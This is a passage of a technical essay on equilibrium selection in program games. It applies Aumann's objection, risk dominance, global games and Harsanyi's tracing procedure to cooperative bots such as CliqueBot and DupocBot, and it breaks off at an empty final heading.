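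With three or more players, some of them may gain by abandoning a payoff-dominant equilibrium together. In an example from van Damme, player 3 can either take an option that gives everyone 1 or let players 1 and 2 choose between two actions, a and b. If both choose a, all three players get 2. If both choose b, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets 0. If they choose differently, everyone gets 0. The equilibrium that gives everyone 2 payoff-dominates the one that gives everyone 1, but players 1 and 2 would do better by switching to b together.

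In a program game, player 3 can get some protection by submitting a program that reads the other two players' programs and lets them play only if both will choose a. If players 1 and 2 then switch to b together, they each earn 1 instead of 2.

### Aumann's objection

In work published in 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann challenged the idea that an agreement on the efficient equilibrium is self-enforcing. He used the following version of the stag hunt, in which C is the efficient action and D the safe one.

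| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Player 1: D | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players earn the most if they both choose C, but C is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with probability above 7/8. Suppose they talk beforehand and agree to play C.

1. If player 1 intends to keep the agreement, she wants player 2 to choose C, because she then earns 9 instead of 0.
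2. If she intends to play D, she still wants player 2 to choose C, because she then earns 8 instead of 7.
3. She will therefore propose C whatever she intends to do.
4. Player 2 knows this, so her proposal tells him nothing about what she will do. If he doubted her before the conversation, he has the same reason to doubt her afterwards.

The difference between 8 and 7 is essential. In the stag hunt from the first section, a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other hunter does, so he gains nothing by persuading the other to hunt the stag.

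Harsanyi and Selten discussed the argument in the postscript to their 1988 book and accepted that communication might not help. They concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must include it in the definition of rationality. Van Damme found their case for giving payoff dominance priority unconvincing.

According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi abandoned the payoff-dominance principle in 1995 because Aumann's argument had convinced him. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, add that he had come to think the principle described which equilibrium players would reach without giving them a reason to choose it.

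Harsanyi (1995) presents his replacement in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. He measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable one if there is no tie. In Aumann's game, a player who expects the other player to choose D loses 7 by choosing C, while one who expects C loses only 1 by choosing D.

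The new theory would not remove every tie in a program game either. Two CliqueBots that differ only by a comment give players the same incentives, so their equilibria would be equally probable.

### Replies to Aumann

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, notes that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin agreed with Aumann's reasoning in 1996 but suspected that talking would still lead players to the efficient equilibrium. Charness and others tested this in the laboratory.

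Gold and Colman defend a different view of rationality, called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" In Aumann's game, the best result for the pair is 9 each, so each player chooses C. This works if both players reason as a team and both know that they do. But Gold and Colman think it would be very hard, and probably impossible, to show that rationality requires people to think of themselves as a team.

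Team reasoning is an awkward foundation for program games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 4, more than any other outcome, so two players who reason as a team would cooperate without reading each other's programs, for example by both submitting CooperateBot. If the library contains several versions of CliqueBot, the pair has several equally good plans, and team reasoning does not determine which one to follow.

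Pulford and colleagues keep individual payoffs but change what players imagine about each other. In their theory, strong Stackelberg reasoning, each player chooses as if the other will anticipate the choice and make the best reply. In Aumann's game, a player who reasons this way expects a payoff of 9 from C and 7 from D, so both players choose C. In any two-player game where one equilibrium payoff-dominates all the others, this reasoning selects that equilibrium, provided best replies never tie.

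Best replies tie in the eight-program table, but the tied replies to any one program all give that program the same payoff, so the calculation still works.

| Program | Its payoff if the other player makes a best reply |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | -1 |
| DefectBot | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | -1 |
| DBot | -1 |
| OBot | 2 |
| EBot | -1 |
| DupocBot | 2 |
| CupodBot | -1 |

OBot does well because the best reply to it is CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates with CooperateBot. But if both players reason this way and submit OBot, their programs defect on each other, and either player could earn 2 by switching to CooperateBot. Pulford and colleagues apply the theory only if the resulting choices form an equilibrium. This condition rules out OBot and leaves DupocBot, however the open question about proof lengths is settled.

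So this way of reasoning selects a program, whereas payoff dominance selects only an outcome. But the result depends on which programs the library contains. If CliqueBot is available, the best reply to it is another CliqueBot, so it also earns 2 and the tie returns. The players also have to reason as if one of them moved first, although they submit their programs at the same time.

### Promises to submit a program

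Duclaux and colleagues describe programs as commitment devices that are transparent to each other. Once a player has submitted a program, the player can no longer change what it does. But the programs read each other only after submission, so while the players are choosing, neither can see what the other will submit, and a promise to submit DupocBot is no more binding than a promise to hunt stag.

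Aumann's argument does not apply to an agreement on DupocBot. It requires that a player who intends to make the safe choice gains when the other player makes the efficient one. DefectBot earns 0 against both DupocBot and another DefectBot, so a player who intends to submit DefectBot gains nothing by persuading the other player to submit DupocBot. The other player also risks little by believing a promise to submit DupocBot. In Aumann's game, a player who chooses C and meets D earns 0 instead of 7, whereas DupocBot and DefectBot both earn 0 against DefectBot.

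The argument does apply to some other fully cooperative equilibria. Suppose the players agree to each choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. A player who intends to submit DefectBot instead earns 2 on average if the other player keeps the agreement, and 0 if the other player also submits DefectBot. So a player would propose the agreement whether or not they intended to keep it, just as in Aumann's game. Payoff dominance ranks this mixture equal to a pair of DupocBots, but a promise to play the mixture is less credible.

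The agreement on DupocBot has a weakness because the equilibrium is not strict. A player who believes the other's promise expects the same payoff from submitting CooperateBot, but would then earn -1 if the promise was false and the other player submitted DefectBot. Keeping to DupocBot avoids this loss. A pair of CliqueBots is a strict equilibrium, so an agreement on CliqueBot does not have this problem.

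Talking can also help players choose between versions of CliqueBot. One player can send the other a file and say "I will submit exactly this". A sender who means it wants the other player to submit the same file. A sender who intends to submit DefectBot earns 0 whichever version of CliqueBot the other player chooses, so has no reason to mislead or to be honest. The recipient loses nothing by submitting the file instead of DefectBot, but could lose 2 by submitting it instead of DupocBot if the sender submits DupocBot.

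Promises are less useful when the players want different equilibria. Player 2 might announce the lopsided program that gives him 2½ and player 1 ½. If he had already submitted it and player 1 could see this, she would do best to submit a matching copy. But they submit at the same time, so she can announce the program with the roles reversed. If both players then keep their word, their programs defect on each other.

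## Comparing two programs by risk dominance

Payoff dominance cannot rank two equilibria with the same payoffs, or two that each favour a different player. Risk dominance sometimes can, because it also depends on the payoffs the players get when their choices don't match.

### The product rule

Suppose each player has two strategies, s and t, and that both players choosing s and both choosing t are strict equilibria. Player i's deviation loss at s is what player i loses by switching to t alone:

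dᵢ(s) = uᵢ(both choose s) − uᵢ(i chooses t, the other chooses s).

The deviation loss at t, written dᵢ(t), is what player i loses by switching alone from t to s. Harsanyi and Selten's rule is that s risk-dominates t if

d₁(s) × d₂(s) > d₁(t) × d₂(t).

In the stag hunt from the first section, a hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 9, so hare risk-dominates stag.

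The reason for multiplying the losses is that the product measures how wide a range of beliefs supports each equilibrium.

1. Let q be the probability that player i assigns to the other player choosing s. Compared with t, choosing s gains dᵢ(s) with probability q and costs dᵢ(t) with probability 1 − q.
2. Strategy s is therefore the better choice if q is above the threshold rᵢ = dᵢ(t) / (dᵢ(s) + dᵢ(t)).
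3. Draw a square with player 1's belief along one side and player 2's along the other. Strategy s is the best reply for both players in a rectangle of area (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), and t is the best reply for both in a rectangle of area r₁r₂.
4. Written out, the first area is d₁(s)d₂(s) and the second is d₁(t)d₂(t), each divided by the same number. The larger product therefore goes with the larger rectangle.

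In the stag hunt, both thresholds are 3/4, so the stag rectangle covers 1/16 of the square and the hare rectangle 9/16. In the remaining 6/16, the hunters' best replies differ. Multiplying out the areas shows that s risk-dominates t if r₁ + r₂ is less than 1. In a symmetric game, this means s is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to choose either strategy.

### The axioms

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four axioms for two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, which van Damme lists.

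1. **Completeness.** Either s risk-dominates t, or t risk-dominates s, or neither does.
2. **Symmetry.** If the game is symmetric and each player prefers a different equilibrium, neither risk-dominates the other.
3. **Best-reply invariance.** Two games with the same best replies have the same risk-dominance relation.
4. **Payoff monotonicity.** Suppose s risk-dominates t or ties with it. If a player's payoff from s then rises and all other payoffs stay the same, s risk-dominates t.

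The proof starts from the third axiom, which implies that only the thresholds r₁ and r₂ matter. In a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria, the thresholds add up to 1, and the second axiom makes this a tie. Raising a player's payoff from s lowers that player's threshold, so by the fourth axiom s risk-dominates the other equilibrium whenever r₁ + r₂ is below 1.

Best-reply invariance is the most demanding of the four. Payoff dominance violates it, as the earlier example of a bonus for hunters showed. Anyone who thinks players should care about such bonuses has a reason to reject the product rule as well.

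In *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games*, Selten (1995) needed eleven axioms to extend the approach to a class of games that can have more than two players, each with two strategies. His measure agrees with the product rule in two-by-two games, but van Damme notes that it can disagree with the 1988 theory in larger games.

### Three pairs of programs

The comparisons below follow from the definition of CliqueBot and the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved for DupocBot and DefectBot. In each pair, the two programs defect against each other.

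| Pair | Both submit the first | Mismatch | Both submit the second | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, DefectBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 and 0 |
| CliqueBot, CliqueBot with a comment | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 and 4 |
| DupocBot, CliqueBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 and 4 |

**DupocBot and DefectBot.** A player who leaves the DupocBot equilibrium loses 2, and a player who leaves the DefectBot equilibrium loses nothing. The threshold for submitting DupocBot is therefore 0. DupocBot is the better choice if there is any chance that the other player submits it, and no worse otherwise. The DefectBot equilibrium is not strict, so the axioms do not technically cover this pair, but comparing beliefs clearly favors DupocBot.

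Payoff dominance and risk dominance both select DupocBot as long as reading the other program does not reduce a player's payoff, so the stag hunt's conflict between efficiency and safety does not arise.

This does not hold for every strategy in the fully cooperative group. Suppose a mixed strategy, treated as a single option, chooses CooperateBot with probability c and otherwise DupocBot or TitForTatBot. A player who switches from this mixture to DefectBot earns 3c instead of 2, a deviation loss of 2 − 3c. A player who switches from DefectBot to the mixture earns −c instead of 0, a deviation loss of c. The mixture therefore risk-dominates DefectBot only if c is below ½. The mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot does not, because its deviation loss is 0 and DefectBot's is 2/3.

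Under the product rule, DefectBot also risk-dominates the partially cooperative equilibrium, in which each player earns 3/2. A player loses nothing by switching from that equilibrium to DefectBot, but loses ½ by switching from DefectBot to it. Payoff dominance reverses this ranking. The product rule is only a rough guide for mixed equilibria, however, because Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by the tracing procedure in games with more than two strategies.

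**Two versions of CliqueBot.** In each equilibrium, either player would lose 2 by deviating, so the two equilibria tie and both thresholds are ½. Every pair of versions ties in this way, so ten versions produce 45 ties.

DupocBot and CliqueBot also tie, which is more surprising because DupocBot cooperates with many programs that CliqueBot defects against. The pairwise test doesn't count this advantage because its table includes only the two programs being compared. If the other player might also submit TitForTatBot, and all three programs are equally likely, DupocBot cooperates with TitForTatBot and its own copy, for an expected payoff of 4/3. CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, for an expected payoff of 2/3.

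### Unequal gains

Risk dominance is more informative when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Suppose the library contains two programs that compare texts. The equal program is the ordinary CliqueBot. The lopsided program is the one from the first section with the roles reversed. If the texts match, player 2 cooperates and player 1 tosses a coin, defecting on heads and cooperating on tails. Player 1 gets 3 on heads and 2 on tails, an average of 2.5, while player 2 gets -1 on heads and 2 on tails, an average of 0.5.

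| | Player 2: equal | Player 2: lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: equal | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: lopsided | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |

Payoff dominance does not rank the two equilibria, because player 1 prefers the lopsided one and player 2 prefers the equal one. The product of the deviation losses is 2 × 2 = 4 at the equal equilibrium and 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 at the lopsided one, so the equal equilibrium is risk-dominant.

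Player 1 should submit the equal program if she thinks player 2 will do so with a probability above 5/9. Player 2 should submit it if he thinks player 1 will do so with a probability above 1/5, because he has little to gain from the lopsided deal. His reluctance to accept that deal outweighs her slight preference for it, so the two thresholds add up to 34/45, which is less than 1.

This is a unanimity game, in which every player gets 0 unless all of them choose the same alternative. A player who deviates alone from an agreement drops to 0, so the deviation loss is the player's payoff from the agreement. The product of the losses is therefore the Nash product from John Nash's bargaining theory, which multiplies the players' gains over having no agreement. Van Damme writes that Harsanyi and Selten wanted their theory to have this property, and that unanimity games were one of its first applications.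 For any number of alternatives, their solution is the one with the largest Nash product, provided no other alternative ties with it.

The rule selects full cooperation from among all the deals that matching programs could carry out in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving from 2 each towards player 1's favourite outcome raises her payoff by some amount x and lowers player 2's by 3x. The product becomes

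(2 + x)(2 − 3x) = 4 − 4x − 3x²,

which is largest at x = 0. Moving towards player 2's favourite outcome has the same effect. Among deals between players with different payoff tables, the Nash product would still give an answer, while an appeal to symmetry would not.

Letting players submit DefectBot does not change this result, because DefectBot earns 0 against both programs, the same as a mismatch. A better outside option can matter, as in an example from van Damme where two players bargain over one dollar and player 1 can take α dollars instead. The Harsanyi–Selten solution gives player 1 the larger of √α and ½, so an option worth 16 cents leaves player 1's share at 50 cents, but one worth 64 cents raises it to 80 cents.

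### Why exact matching matters

The link with the Nash product requires every mismatch to give the same payoffs as no agreement. Text-comparing programs meet this condition because they defect against any program whose text differs from their own, but more lenient programs do not.

Suppose a player worries about stray spaces and writes the equal program to cooperate half the time when the texts differ. The lopsided program still defects on a mismatch, so when the two programs meet, it earns 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the equal program earns -0.5.

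| | Player 2: lenient equal | Player 2: lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: lenient equal | 2, 2 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| Player 1: lopsided | 1.5, -0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |

Both equilibria remain, with the same payoffs as before, so their Nash products are still 4 and 1.25. But either player now loses only 0.5 by leaving the equal equilibrium, while player 1 loses 3 and player 2 loses 1 by leaving the lopsided one. The products of the deviation losses are 0.25 and 3, so leniency towards mismatches switches risk dominance to the lopsided equilibrium and makes the fair program the riskier one to submit.

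### Programs that renegotiate

A program can also respond to a mismatch by looking for a better outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study such programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using the example of two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time.

Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each player. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

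This is a unanimity game with Nash products of 3, 3 and 1, so risk dominance rules out slot 3 and leaves a tie between the other two. The players can easily fail to meet if each expects the other to give in to a firm demand, because each then submits a program that always chooses their own favourite slot, and both get 0.

A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players.

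1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, run the default program against it.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same replacement, play it. Otherwise, play the default outcome.

In the meeting example, both programs could replace every mismatch with slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if both players add the same replacement rule to their programs, neither can end up worse off, whatever the default programs are. They also prove that a player loses nothing by adding such a rule if nobody punishes renegotiation. Not punishing renegotiation means that when it fails, the other program treats the renegotiator as it would have treated the default program alone.

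But the players still have to choose the same replacement, which brings back the original problem. Player 1 would rather replace a mismatch with slot 1, and player 2 with slot 2. To address this, each program names a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other player's program. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for one player without being worse for the other.

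With programs of this kind, each player can secure at least their lowest payoff among the game's efficient outcomes, which is 1 for each player in the meeting example. A player can safely accept outcomes up to this point, because this gives the other player no reason to hold out for more. The proof assumes that each player is certain of this. It also assumes that the selection rule never makes either player worse off when the overlap grows by outcomes that are at least as good for both as the current choice.

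The players also need to use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language, and show that the players have no conflict of interest over the rule, since a player can adjust the set of acceptable outcomes to make up for a less favourable one. Choosing a rule is the same kind of problem as choosing between versions of CliqueBot, where risk dominance gives a tie.

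The guarantee adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome in which one player defects and the other cooperates is efficient, because any change that helps the cooperator hurts the defector. The lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore -1, and a player can secure 0 by submitting DefectBot.

Simple renegotiation would still change the comparison between the equal and lopsided programs. If both players' programs replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, a mismatch gives each player 2. Player 2 would then rather cause a mismatch than accept 0.5, so the lopsided pair is no longer an equilibrium. Player 1 can foresee this and may insist on a replacement rule that favours her. The players would then be bargaining over the rule instead of the program.

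### Small doubts about the payoffs

The axioms describe risk dominance without explaining why players would follow it. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the main independent argument that they would. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range, and each player observes the draw with a small private error. A strategy is dominated if another one earns more whatever the other player does. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who repeatedly rule out dominated strategies are left with the risk-dominant choice.

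Van Damme's handbook chapter illustrates the argument with a stag hunt in which the value of hunting hare, x, could be anything from -1 to 4.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| Hunter 1: hare | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

1. If x is below 0, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does. If x is above 3, hunting hare is better.
2. A hunter who observes a value just above 0 thinks the other may well have observed one below 0 and will then hunt stag. This is enough to make stag the better choice for the first hunter too.
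3. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher values, and the range in which both hunt stag spreads upwards. The range in which both hunt hare spreads downwards from 3.
4. The two ranges meet where a hunter is indifferent. At that point the other hunter's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other hunts stag with probability ½. Stag then earns 2 on average and hare earns x + ½, which makes the border x = 3/2.

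The deviation losses are 3 − x at stag and x at hare, so they are also equal at 3/2. If x is actually 2, both hunters hunt hare even though they can be almost certain that hunting stag together would give them twice the payoff.

Yildiz states the conditions in full in the lecture notes *Global Games*. The most restrictive is that a continuous path must lead from the actual payoffs to payoffs at which the selected strategy is dominant, and the strategy must be risk-dominant all along the path. The reasoning in step 2 cannot start without payoffs at which the strategy is dominant. Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, warns that this condition may fail when the payoffs result from decisions inside the model.

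Program games provide a clear example of such a failure. Two copies of the same CliqueBot both cooperate, and two different versions both defect. Whatever the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, neither version can do better than the other against every opponent. Uncertainty about the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs therefore cannot break the tie between two versions of CliqueBot, or between CliqueBot and DupocBot.

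The argument is not needed to favor DupocBot over DefectBot. Both programs get the same payoff against DefectBot, so neither strictly dominates the other and the theorem does not apply. But DupocBot does at least as well as DefectBot against both programs whenever mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

The argument does support the equal program against the original lopsided one. Suppose the players are unsure of S, the payoff from cooperating alone, which is really -1. The lopsided deal gives player 2 an average of (2 + S)/2. If S is below -2, this is negative, so player 2 would rather cause a mismatch than accept the deal, and the equal program is his better choice whatever player 1 submits. Player 1 can work this out and submits the equal program too. The same reasoning then extends to higher values of S, up to S = 1.2, where the two products are equal. The true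 value of -1 is well below that limit, so both players submit the equal program.

This depends on the players being privately unsure of the payoffs and believing that values below -2 are possible. Two companies estimating the value of a joint project might meet both conditions, but entrants in a programming tournament with published scores would not, because everyone would know the payoffs exactly.

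The size of the private errors relative to the players' initial uncertainty about the payoffs also matters. In the theorem, the errors shrink while that uncertainty stays fixed. Yildiz shows in a 2024 version of the lectures that if both shrink together at a suitable rate, either equilibrium can result, depending on what the players expected at the start.

With more than two players, global games and Harsanyi and Selten's theory can disagree. Van Damme considers a stag hunt in which each of n hunters gets 1 if all hunt stag, while a hunter who hunts hare always gets x. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects stag if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x, and the global game selects it if x is less than 1/n. With two hunters, both methods select stag when x is below ½. With three, the threshold is about 0.38 for Harsanyi and Selten's theory and 0.33 for the global game, so at x = 0.35 the theory selects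 stag and the global game selects hare.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the approach to games with more players and more actions in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*. A single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed. Their theorem also requires that the actions can be ordered so that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. Three versions of CliqueBot cannot be ordered this way. Switching from version 1 to version 2 changes a player's payoff by -2, 2 or 0 if the opponent submits version 1, 2 or 3 respectively, so the gain falls when the opponent switches from version 2 to version 3. Any other order of the versions has the same problem.

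### Cycles

Pairwise comparisons may also fail to produce a winner. Van Damme notes that risk dominance need not be transitive with more than two strategies, so A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. This can happen if programs are lenient towards some opponents, but not in a unanimity game, where the equilibrium with the largest Nash product beats all the others.

Three programs, A, B and C, each have their name in the first line. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself. A also cooperates half the time with a program named C, B with a program named A, and C with a program named B. In every other case they defect. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

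| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| B | -0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | -0.5 | 2 |

Two copies of any of these programs form a strict equilibrium. A player loses 2.5 by switching from A to B when the other player submits A, but only 0.5 by switching from B to A when the other submits B. The products of the two players' losses are 6.25 for A and 0.25 for B, so A risk-dominates B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A.

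Leaving the third program out of each comparison does not cause the cycle. C is not a best reply to any mixture of A and B. Harsanyi and Selten's own definition discards such strategies before comparing two equilibria, so it gives the same result.

Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed a transitive alternative called resistance dominance in 1989. It measures how likely a switch by the other players to another equilibrium must be before a player would want to switch too. Even a transitive rule could not choose among A, B and C unless it depended on their names, because replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout leaves the table unchanged.

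## Running the tracing procedure and the full Harsanyi–Selten solution

Pairwise comparisons can end in a tie or a cycle, so Harsanyi and Selten needed a way to get from players' uncertainty about each other to a single equilibrium. They used the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi had published in 1975. Players start from a prior, the probabilities they first assign to each other's choices, and gradually replace it with what the other player is planning to do. Harsanyi (1976), in *A solution concept for n-person noncooperative games*, described the theory he was developing with Selten as two steps, assigning a prior and then tracing from it. The choice of prior matters because different priors can lead to different equilibria.

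### The linear tracing procedure

The basic version has a stage t that runs from 0 to 1. At stage t, a player weighs the payoff against the prior by 1 − t and the payoff against the other player's current strategy by t. If the prior is p and the other player's current strategy is s, then strategy x is worth

(1 − t) × u(x, p) + t × u(x, s),

where u(x, y) is the player's payoff from x when the other player uses y.

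1. At t = 0 only the prior counts, and each player chooses a best reply to it.
2. As t rises, each player's current strategy has to remain a best reply in this modified game. A player whose strategy stops being one switches.
3. At t = 1 the prior no longer counts, so the two strategies form an equilibrium of the original game.

If the players' best replies to the prior already form an equilibrium, neither player ever switches. Mitzkewitz (2018) points out in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* that each strategy is then a best reply to both the prior and the other player's strategy, and therefore to any weighted average of the two.

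In the stag hunt from the first section, two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3. Suppose hunter 1 initially thinks hunter 2 will hunt stag with probability 0.9, while hunter 2 thinks hunter 1 will do so with probability 0.5. Hunter 1 then expects 3.6 from hunting stag and plans to do it, while hunter 2 expects only 2 from hunting stag and plans to hunt hare.

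As t rises, each hunter gives more weight to the other's plan. Hunter 1 expects 3.6(1 − t) from the stag, which falls to 3 at t = 1/6. Hunter 2 expects 2(1 − t) + 4t from the stag, which reaches 3 only at t = 1/2. Hunter 1 therefore switches to hare before Hunter 2 would switch to stag. Both then plan to hunt hare, and neither has a reason to change plans as t rises further.

The result changes if hunter 2 starts out more optimistic about hunter 1.

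| Hunter 2's prior that hunter 1 hunts stag | Hunter 1 would switch at | Hunter 2 would switch at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1/6 | 1/2 | Both hunt hare |
| 0.70 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Not unique |
| 0.74 | 1/6 | 1/26 | Both hunt stag |

### When the path is not unique

In the middle row, both hunters become willing to switch at the same moment. If only hunter 1 switches, they both end up hunting hare, and if only hunter 2 switches, they both end up hunting stag. A third path leads to the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. The linear procedure does not determine which path to follow.

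*Two Simple Proofs of the Feasibility of the Linear Tracing Procedure* (2000) gives direct proofs that there is always at least one path from t = 0 to t = 1. For almost all priors there is only one, but the exceptions include symmetric games, which are common among program games.

Harsanyi's second version, the logarithmic tracing procedure, always gives a single answer. It adds the following term to each player's payoff:

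ε(1 − t)α × (the sum of ln x(a) over all the player's strategies a).

Here x(a) is the probability of strategy a, ε is a small positive number, and α is a constant that adjusts for the size of the player's payoffs. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so players give every strategy positive probability. The logarithmic term also gives each player exactly one best reply at t = 0. The procedure follows the resulting curve to t = 1 and then lets ε shrink to zero.

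Whenever the linear version gives a single answer, the logarithmic version gives the same one. Van Damme reports that Schanuel, Simon and Zame found gaps in the original construction in 1991. They also showed that the construction works for all but finitely many values of ε.

If players choose between two versions of CliqueBot and the prior gives each version a probability of ½, both versions have an expected payoff of 1 at t = 0, so the linear procedure does not determine a starting point. The extra logarithmic term is largest when a player gives both versions equal probability, so both players mix equally at t = 0. Each player then stays indifferent at every later stage, and the procedure ends at equal mixing.

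### The prior for comparing two equilibria

Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by tracing from the bicentric prior. Suppose the players are sure that the solution is one of two equilibria, e and f.

1. Each player assumes that the other already knows which one it is. The player gives e a probability of z and f a probability of 1 − z, and makes a best reply.
2. The other player does not know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
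3. The prior probability of a strategy is therefore the share of values of z for which it is the best reply. Strategies that tie divide their share equally.

If tracing from this prior leads to e, then e risk-dominates f. If it leads to neither e nor f, neither risk-dominates the other.

In the stag hunt, stag is the best reply only if z is above 3/4, so the prior gives stag a probability of 1/4. Hare is both hunters' best reply to this prior, and the path stays at hare. In any two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, this method selects the same equilibrium as the product rule.

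The bicentric prior also explains the n-player condition (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x from the previous section. In that game, a hunter gets x for hunting hare, and 1 for hunting stag if everyone else does too, so the prior probability that any one hunter hunts stag is 1 − x. The probability that all n − 1 others do so is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and a hunter should hunt stag if this is greater than x.

In 1985, Werner Güth objected to using the first step in games with more than two players. A player who assumes that all the others know the solution also assumes they will all choose the same equilibrium, which removes part of the strategic problem. He suggested treating each opponent's choice as independent.

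When players have more than two strategies, the prior can give weight to a strategy that belongs to neither equilibrium. The comparison between the pair of DupocBots and the pair of DefectBots in the eight-program table is an example. If the other player submits DupocBot with probability z and DefectBot otherwise, DupocBot and TitForTatBot both earn 2z, and no other program does better. The bicentric prior therefore gives DupocBot and TitForTatBot a probability of ½ each and DefectBot none. Against this prior, DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot all earn 2, so the tracing path is not unique. The full theory avoids this problem by simplifying the table before it compares equilibria.

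### The steps of the full theory

The 1988 theory uses tracing to find candidates, compare them and settle ties. Van Damme and Mitzkewitz both summarize the procedure, outlined below.

1. Write the game in standard form, which treats each decision point as a separate agent and records which agents belong to the same player. In a program game each player decides only once, so this is the ordinary payoff table.
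2. Perturb the game by assuming that players choose every strategy with at least a small probability ε, if only by mistake. Solve this game, then let ε shrink to zero.
3. Decompose the game. If some group of players can ignore what everyone else does, solve their part first.
4. Reduce the game. Remove inferior strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy is a best reply in all the same cases and in further cases as well. Merge strategies if the choice between them makes no difference to anyone, and then those where it makes no difference to the player who is choosing. Return to step 3 if the game now decomposes.
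5. List the candidates. Find the smallest sets of strategies that contain every best reply to beliefs confined to the set, and trace from a uniform prior within each set. A strict equilibrium forms such a set by itself.
6. Compare the candidates, by payoff dominance first and by risk dominance if that does not decide. Keep the least dominated ones and repeat until no more drop out.
7. If several candidates remain, average their strategies, trace from this average, and put the resulting equilibrium in their place. Repeat the comparison if other candidates are left.

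Van Damme notes that, because of the mistakes in step 2, a strategy that is dominated in the original game may not be dominated in the perturbed one, so the theory can select an equilibrium that uses it. Listing the same strategy twice can also change the solution, because players then choose it by mistake twice as often.

### Tracing the eight-program table

The calculation below is original. It starts from the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved and applies the tracing procedure, which they did not use. It skips the perturbation and reduction steps of the full 1988 solution.

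Under a uniform prior, each of the eight programs has probability 1/8, so a program's expected payoff at t = 0 is the average of its row in the payoff table.

| Program | Sum of payoffs | Payoff against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 15 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 13 | 2 |
| OBot | 11 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | 7 | 2 |
| EBot | 7 | -1 |
| CupodBot | 7 | -1 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 0 |
| DBot | 0 | -1 |

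DupocBot has the highest sum, so both players start with it. At stage t, it is then worth

(15/8)(1 − t) + 2t.

No program earns more than 2 against DupocBot, and every other program earns less than DupocBot against the prior. DupocBot is therefore the only best reply for every t below 1, and the path ends with both players submitting it. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot tie with it only at t = 1, when the prior has no weight.

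Payoff dominance left all the fully cooperative strategies tied. Tracing breaks the tie because a player with a uniform prior expects to meet some unusual programs. DupocBot earns 1 more than TitForTatBot against each of OBot and CupodBot, and the same against every other program.

The full theory reaches the same answer in a different way. If players occasionally choose each program by mistake, the reduction step removes seven of the eight programs.

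1. TitForTatBot and CupodBot never earn more than DupocBot and sometimes earn less. DBot compares in the same way with EBot. All three drop out.
2. OBot earns more than DupocBot only against TitForTatBot. Players now choose TitForTatBot only by mistake, and DupocBot's larger gains from other mistakes outweigh this advantage, so OBot drops out.
3. CooperateBot earns more than DupocBot only against OBot, so it drops out next.
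4. DefectBot and EBot earn more than DupocBot only against CooperateBot, so they drop out last.

Only DupocBot remains, and there is nothing left to trace.

### How easily the result changes

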